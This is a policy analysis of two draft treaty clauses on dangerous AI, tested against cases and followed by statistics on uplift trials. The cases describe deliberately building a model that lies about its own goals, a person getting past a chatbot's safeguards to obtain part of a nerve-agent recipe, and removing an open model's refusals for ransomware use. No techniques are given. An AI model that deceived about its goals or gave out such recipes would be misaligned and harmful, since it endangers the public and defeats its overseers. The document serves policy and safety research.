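| Developer | A "covered developer" is any company, person or public body, civil or military, that uses more than 10^25 operations of its own to train a model, in one run or several, for any purpose. It needs a permit from the international inspectorate before training, and another before it releases or runs a model with a dangerous capability. | Each party shall decide under its domestic law which developers need a licence. |
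| Individuals | A person commits an offence only by making, altering, supplying or using a model with the intention of causing severe harm or helping someone else to cause it. | Each party shall punish anyone who intentionally and without right develops, supplies or uses a dangerous AI technology. A party may require dishonest or criminal intent. |
| Research | Research in a contained environment needs no permit to run a model, if the researcher reports any escape within 72 hours. Training permits have no exemption. Nobody may prosecute, sue or suspend a person for testing a released model, invited or not, if that person does no damage and reports flaws privately to the developer first. | Parties may recognise the contributions of legitimate researchers, to the extent that domestic law permits. |
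| Investigation | Inspectors may examine chips, training records and models. They may not demand users' conversations, and no state may use their findings for any other purpose. | Each party shall apply its investigative powers to these acts, to other offences that people commit by means of AI, and to electronic evidence of any crime, with safeguards as appropriate under its domestic law. |
| Review | The parties review every figure after two years. If they cannot agree on new ones, the computing limit falls by two-thirds, but never below 10^24 operations. | A party may propose amendments five years after entry into force. |

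The loose clause's one advantage is that governments could agree on it much sooner, because they have already accepted most of its wording in another treaty.

### A researcher who builds a small deceptive model

A doctoral student trains a small model to give false answers about its own goals, then checks whether standard safety tests detect this. Training the model takes 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the strict clause's limit, so she needs no permit. She also commits no offence, because she does not intend severe harm.

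The words "of its own" matter here because students rarely train a model from scratch. A student would probably download a published model and retrain it. If the limit also counted the original developer's operations, an afternoon spent retraining a large model would make her a covered developer.

Under the loose clause, a model that deceives people "can cause harm", and she developed it intentionally. Whether she has committed a crime then depends on whether she acted "without right". If her country requires a licence for such work and she has none, she has committed a crime, while a student with an identical model in the next country may not have. A state could protect her by requiring criminal intent, but this is optional. The research item would not help her in court, because a government can recognise researchers' contributions and still prosecute her.

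### An outsider who tests a product without permission

A retired chemist spends a weekend trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards, until the chatbot gives him part of a recipe for a nerve agent. He sends the conversation to the developer and tells nobody else. The developer's terms of service forbid such attempts, and he never asked for permission.

The strict clause protects the chemist from prosecution, a lawsuit and the loss of his account because it covers testers "invited or not". Existing proposals often lack those words. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators who work inside a developer, suggests writing a safe harbour into the evaluation agreement that would apply only while evaluators follow agreed methods and stay within the authorised scope. Those conditions are sensible for people who handle unreleased models, but the chemist has no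 agreement. In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne launched a standard authorisation for good-faith AI testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It is voluntary, so it can't help someone who tests the product of a company that hasn't adopted it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closer to the strict clause. It recommends that safe harbours protect testers from legal claims and account suspensions, and that testers show afterwards that they kept to the stated conditions. Developers could start by publishing permission to test, as organisations with vulnerability disclosure policies already do.

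Outside researchers have had little protection so far. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers gave independent researchers comprehensive protection, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour. American copyright law may not forbid some common testing techniques, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says that researchers still risk liability for other techniques, including under anti-hacking law.

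The loose clause could make the chemist a criminal, with his honest report as the evidence against him. If breaking the terms of service counts as acting "without right", he intentionally used a dangerous AI technology without right.

If he had posted the recipe online, he would have lost the strict clause's protection, because he would not have reported the flaw privately first. The company could then close his account, and his country could prosecute him under its own laws. He would still not have committed an offence under the agreement unless he meant to cause severe harm.

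### A criminal who retrains an open-weight model

A man downloads a published model and spends $20,000 removing its tendency to refuse requests and retraining it on records of successful break-ins. He then uses the model to lock a hospital's files and demands $2 million.

The strict clause does not cover the extortionist, because his retraining uses far less than 10^25 operations and he does not intend 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the UN cybercrime convention already makes his attack a crime. Its Article 19(3), in the text published by Treaty Database, also lets states punish preparation for an offence, so police in some countries could arrest him for the retraining if they could prove what he was planning. Lowering the harm threshold to cover him would mostly duplicate those rules, and would also make minor wrongdoers guilty of an international offence.

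The strict clause helps prevent the attack mainly through its duties on the original developer, who had to measure the model "after any retraining that costs less than $1 million". That includes the version this man made. If that version passed the hacking test, the developer could not have published the weights without a permit. Testing the model only with its safeguards off would have missed whatever ability he added with the break-in records.

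The loose clause easily covers the man, since he "adapted" the model primarily to cause harm. But courts could convict him without it, and the clause does not require the developer to do anything unless national law does.

### A company that calls a very large training run research

A company plans to use 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model and describes the project as a scientific study of how large models learn. Under the strict clause, the description makes no difference, because the limit applies to training "for any purpose" and training permits have no research exemption. Dividing the work into four stages of 7.5 × 10^24 operations wouldn't avoid the limit either, because the clause covers training in "one run or several".

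Under the loose clause, domestic law decides whether the company needs a licence. A government that hopes the company will lead the field can call the project legitimate research and require no licence. The company's foreign rivals would then ask their own governments for the same treatment.

A treaty can also deal with claimed purposes by presuming a bad one. *Article II*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains draft treaty wording that defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised development that exceeds its limits as aimed at creating superintelligence. This prevents developers from using a harmless purpose as a defence, but it also attributes an extreme aim to a company that exceeded the limit to forecast the weather. The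 strict clause also covers that company, but accuses it only of training without a permit.

### A government that prosecutes a satirist

Governments already prosecute people for AI images of politicians. In May 2025 Indonesian police arrested an art student who had posted an AI-generated image of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor. They charged her under a law on manipulating electronic information and released her after she apologised (Uli and Indra 2025, *Police release ITB student arrested over 'indecent' meme*). The charges carried up to 12 years in prison (VOI, *Prabowo Subianto And Jokowi's Kiss Meme*). In July 2026 another Indonesian accused by police over a satirical post was free but still a suspect (Uli 2026, *Meme creator's release fails to ease free speech fears*).

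The same month, Indian police arrested a 19-year-old over posts about the chief minister of Odisha state, alleging that he had circulated obscene and defamatory AI-altered images. Officers found his account during routine patrols of social media, according to IANS's *Odisha* (2026).

None of these images could cause severe harm under the strict clause, which lists the kinds of incident that count and sets a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Governments could still prosecute the satirists under their own laws, but they couldn't claim that the agreement required it or use inspection records as evidence.

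The loose clause includes "significant harm to persons, property, public order or state security". Indonesian police used similar language in August 2026, when they arrested two people over posts about the president's statement that Iran had nuclear weapons. Police said the posts threatened "the integrity of the nation and state", according to Amnesty International Indonesia's *Release citizens arrested for social media posts on Prabowo's Iran statement* (2026). The organisation said this contradicted a ruling by Indonesia's Constitutional Court. If a treaty contained the loose clause, the government could present such arrests as complying with it.

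The loose clause's investigative powers would also reach further than the UN convention's rules on cooperation, which cover only the convention's own offences and other crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even that four-year test excludes little. The two people arrested in August faced up to four years, so their case meets the test, though it would not if the rule said "more than" four years. The student's case would meet the test under either wording. TechRadar's *Singapore man faces 10 years in jail for creating AI crocodile image* reports that a man faces up to ten years over an AI image that led officials to close a reservoir. His image did real public harm, but the case shows that laws on AI falsehoods can easily meet a four-year test.

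The UN convention's article on forgery excludes satire with a short condition on intent. It covers inauthentic data only if the person intends others to rely on it "for legal purposes" as if it were authentic. The article therefore covers a forged land deed but not a satirical picture of two presidents kissing.

### A state agency that builds an attack model

An intelligence service obtains an unreleased model from a company in its own country. The service uses 10^23 operations to retrain the model to disable foreign power grids.

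Under the loose clause the agency acts lawfully, because its own country's law authorises the work and it therefore does not act "without right".

The strict clause covers public bodies, "civil or military", but it still misses this agency. Because the agency used only a hundredth of the computing limit, the words "of its own" exempt it, as they exempted the doctoral student. Drafters could close the gap by also covering anyone who retrains a model that already has a dangerous capability. This would rarely affect the student, because the clause measures models after retraining, so a model that a developer could publish without a permit would have no dangerous capability. The addition would mainly apply to people with restricted models, such as the agency, a company's partners or a thief. Models published before the agreement took effect would need a separate rule, since their weights are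 already on private computers.

The agency would then need a permit from the "international inspectorate" before using the model against a power grid. If the clause said "national", the agency would be asking its own government. Governments that want to keep their intelligence work out of the agreement would probably resist the international version.

Punishing individuals, as the cybercrime treaties do, does not restrain a state that approves of what its employees do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an approach modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first article of MIRI's draft forbids signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to permit such work within their jurisdiction. The strict clause would need a similar sentence that binds governments directly.

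### Why one trial cannot settle a threshold of 2

Under the strict clause, a model is dangerous if it at least doubles novices' success rate. In a hypothetical test, 20 of 40 novices complete a laboratory task with the model, and 10 of another 40 complete it without the model. The success rates are 50% and 25%, so the measured uplift is exactly 2.0.

Chance affects how many people succeed in each group. If 12 people in the group without the model had succeeded, the uplift would have been 1.7, and if 8 had succeeded, it would have been 2.5. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

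The calculation for a ratio like this one uses logarithms. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is √(1/20 − 1/40 + 1/10 − 1/40) = √0.1, or about 0.32. The natural logarithm of 2.0 is 0.69, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.62, on either side, from 0.07 to 1.31. Converting these back into ratios gives an interval from about 1.1 to 3.7.

The trial is therefore consistent with a model that barely helps and with one that nearly quadruples success. A treaty that relied on the measured figure alone would often misclassify models. With groups of this size, a model whose true uplift is 1.5 would have a measured uplift of 2 or more in roughly one trial in five, and a model whose true uplift is 2.5 would have a measured uplift below 2 about as often.

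Larger groups help, but the number of people needed depends on how far the true uplift is from the threshold of 2. The table gives the group size at which a trial has an 80% chance of producing an interval entirely on the correct side of the threshold, assuming that 25% of people succeed without AI.

| True uplift | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no help) | 25% | About 100 |
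| 1.5 | 37.5% | About 440 |
| 2.0 | 50% | No number is enough |
| 2.5 | 62.5% | About 570 |
| 3.0 | 75% | About 160 |

Real trials are harder still, because few novices complete difficult laboratory work. Before their trial of 153 novices, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core steps, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would be enough. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group succeeded. The measured uplift was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so this trial could not show whether the true uplift was above or below a threshold of 2 either. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, showing that a model with a true uplift of 3 is above the threshold takes about 870 people in each group, or about 270,000 hours of laboratory time in total at the 156 hours per person that the trial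 offered.

The annex would also have to fix details that can change the result:

- The task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A threshold of 2 might therefore cover a model on computer tasks and miss it on laboratory work.
- The formula. That study's headline figure, 4.16, compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures). The ratio of its success rates is about 3.4. In the invented trial, the uplift is 2.0 as a ratio of success rates but 3.0 as a ratio of odds.
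- The people counted. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group's lead in cell culture was statistically significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but not among everyone who enrolled.

#### A rule for unclear results

Because some results will always be unclear, a treaty has to specify how to classify a model when the interval includes 2. If such models count as safe, developers benefit from running small trials. With groups of 40, a model with a true uplift of 3 would count as safe about seven times in ten. If such models count as dangerous, developers have a reason to pay for larger trials, but with groups of 40, a model that gives no help at all would count as dangerous more than half the time.

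A reasonable compromise would apply temporary limits, such as restricting access to approved users, while the developer runs a second trial of a size fixed in the annex. Testers would pool the results of both trials, and the model would count as dangerous if the combined result was still unclear. Developers would have to register every trial before it started so that they couldn't repeat trials and report only the lowest result.

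Testers can also learn more from each participant by recording how far people get as well as whether they finish. Hong and colleagues found the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, although slightly fewer of its members completed the core sequence.

Arms control offers a precedent for allowing some error. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Engineers could not predict an explosion's exact size. Instructions to the American ambassador in Moscow, published by the US State Department, record an understanding that "one or two slight unintended breaches per year" would not violate the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine note that people commonly called this the "whoops" clause.

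Each side also had difficulty measuring the other's tests. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of the treaty, reported that American estimates of Soviet explosions could be wrong by a factor of two, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons could look like one of 300. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on closer measurements at the test sites.

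An AI agreement could similarly tolerate a training run that produces a more capable model than the developer predicted, if the developer reports the result and keeps the model contained. It should not extend that tolerance to releases because, unlike an oversized nuclear test, a release is not a single event that ends quickly, and the developer can't recall published weights.

### Signs that a draft is too wide or too narrow

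A draft is probably too wide if:

- a lawful act becomes an offence only because someone used AI to do it
- the harm has no minimum size, or includes "public order"
- an ordinary technique, such as retraining a model, meets the definition by itself
- breaking a company's terms of service can make someone a criminal
- researchers depend on a government that "may" recognise them, or on a developer's invitation
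- a parliament can bring new conduct under the agreement by raising a maximum sentence
- officials can use the agreement's powers to investigate acts it does not prohibit

A draft is probably too narrow if:

- a developer can avoid a duty by describing its purpose differently or dividing its training run
- the duties leave out military and intelligence agencies, or let a state license its own projects
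- it covers only models that someone designed to do harm
- testers measure a model only with its safeguards on, or only before retraining
- an inconclusive trial counts in the developer's favour
- every duty depends on a person's intention, so nobody is responsible for what an agent does on its own initiative
- old figures stay in force whenever the parties can't agree on new ones
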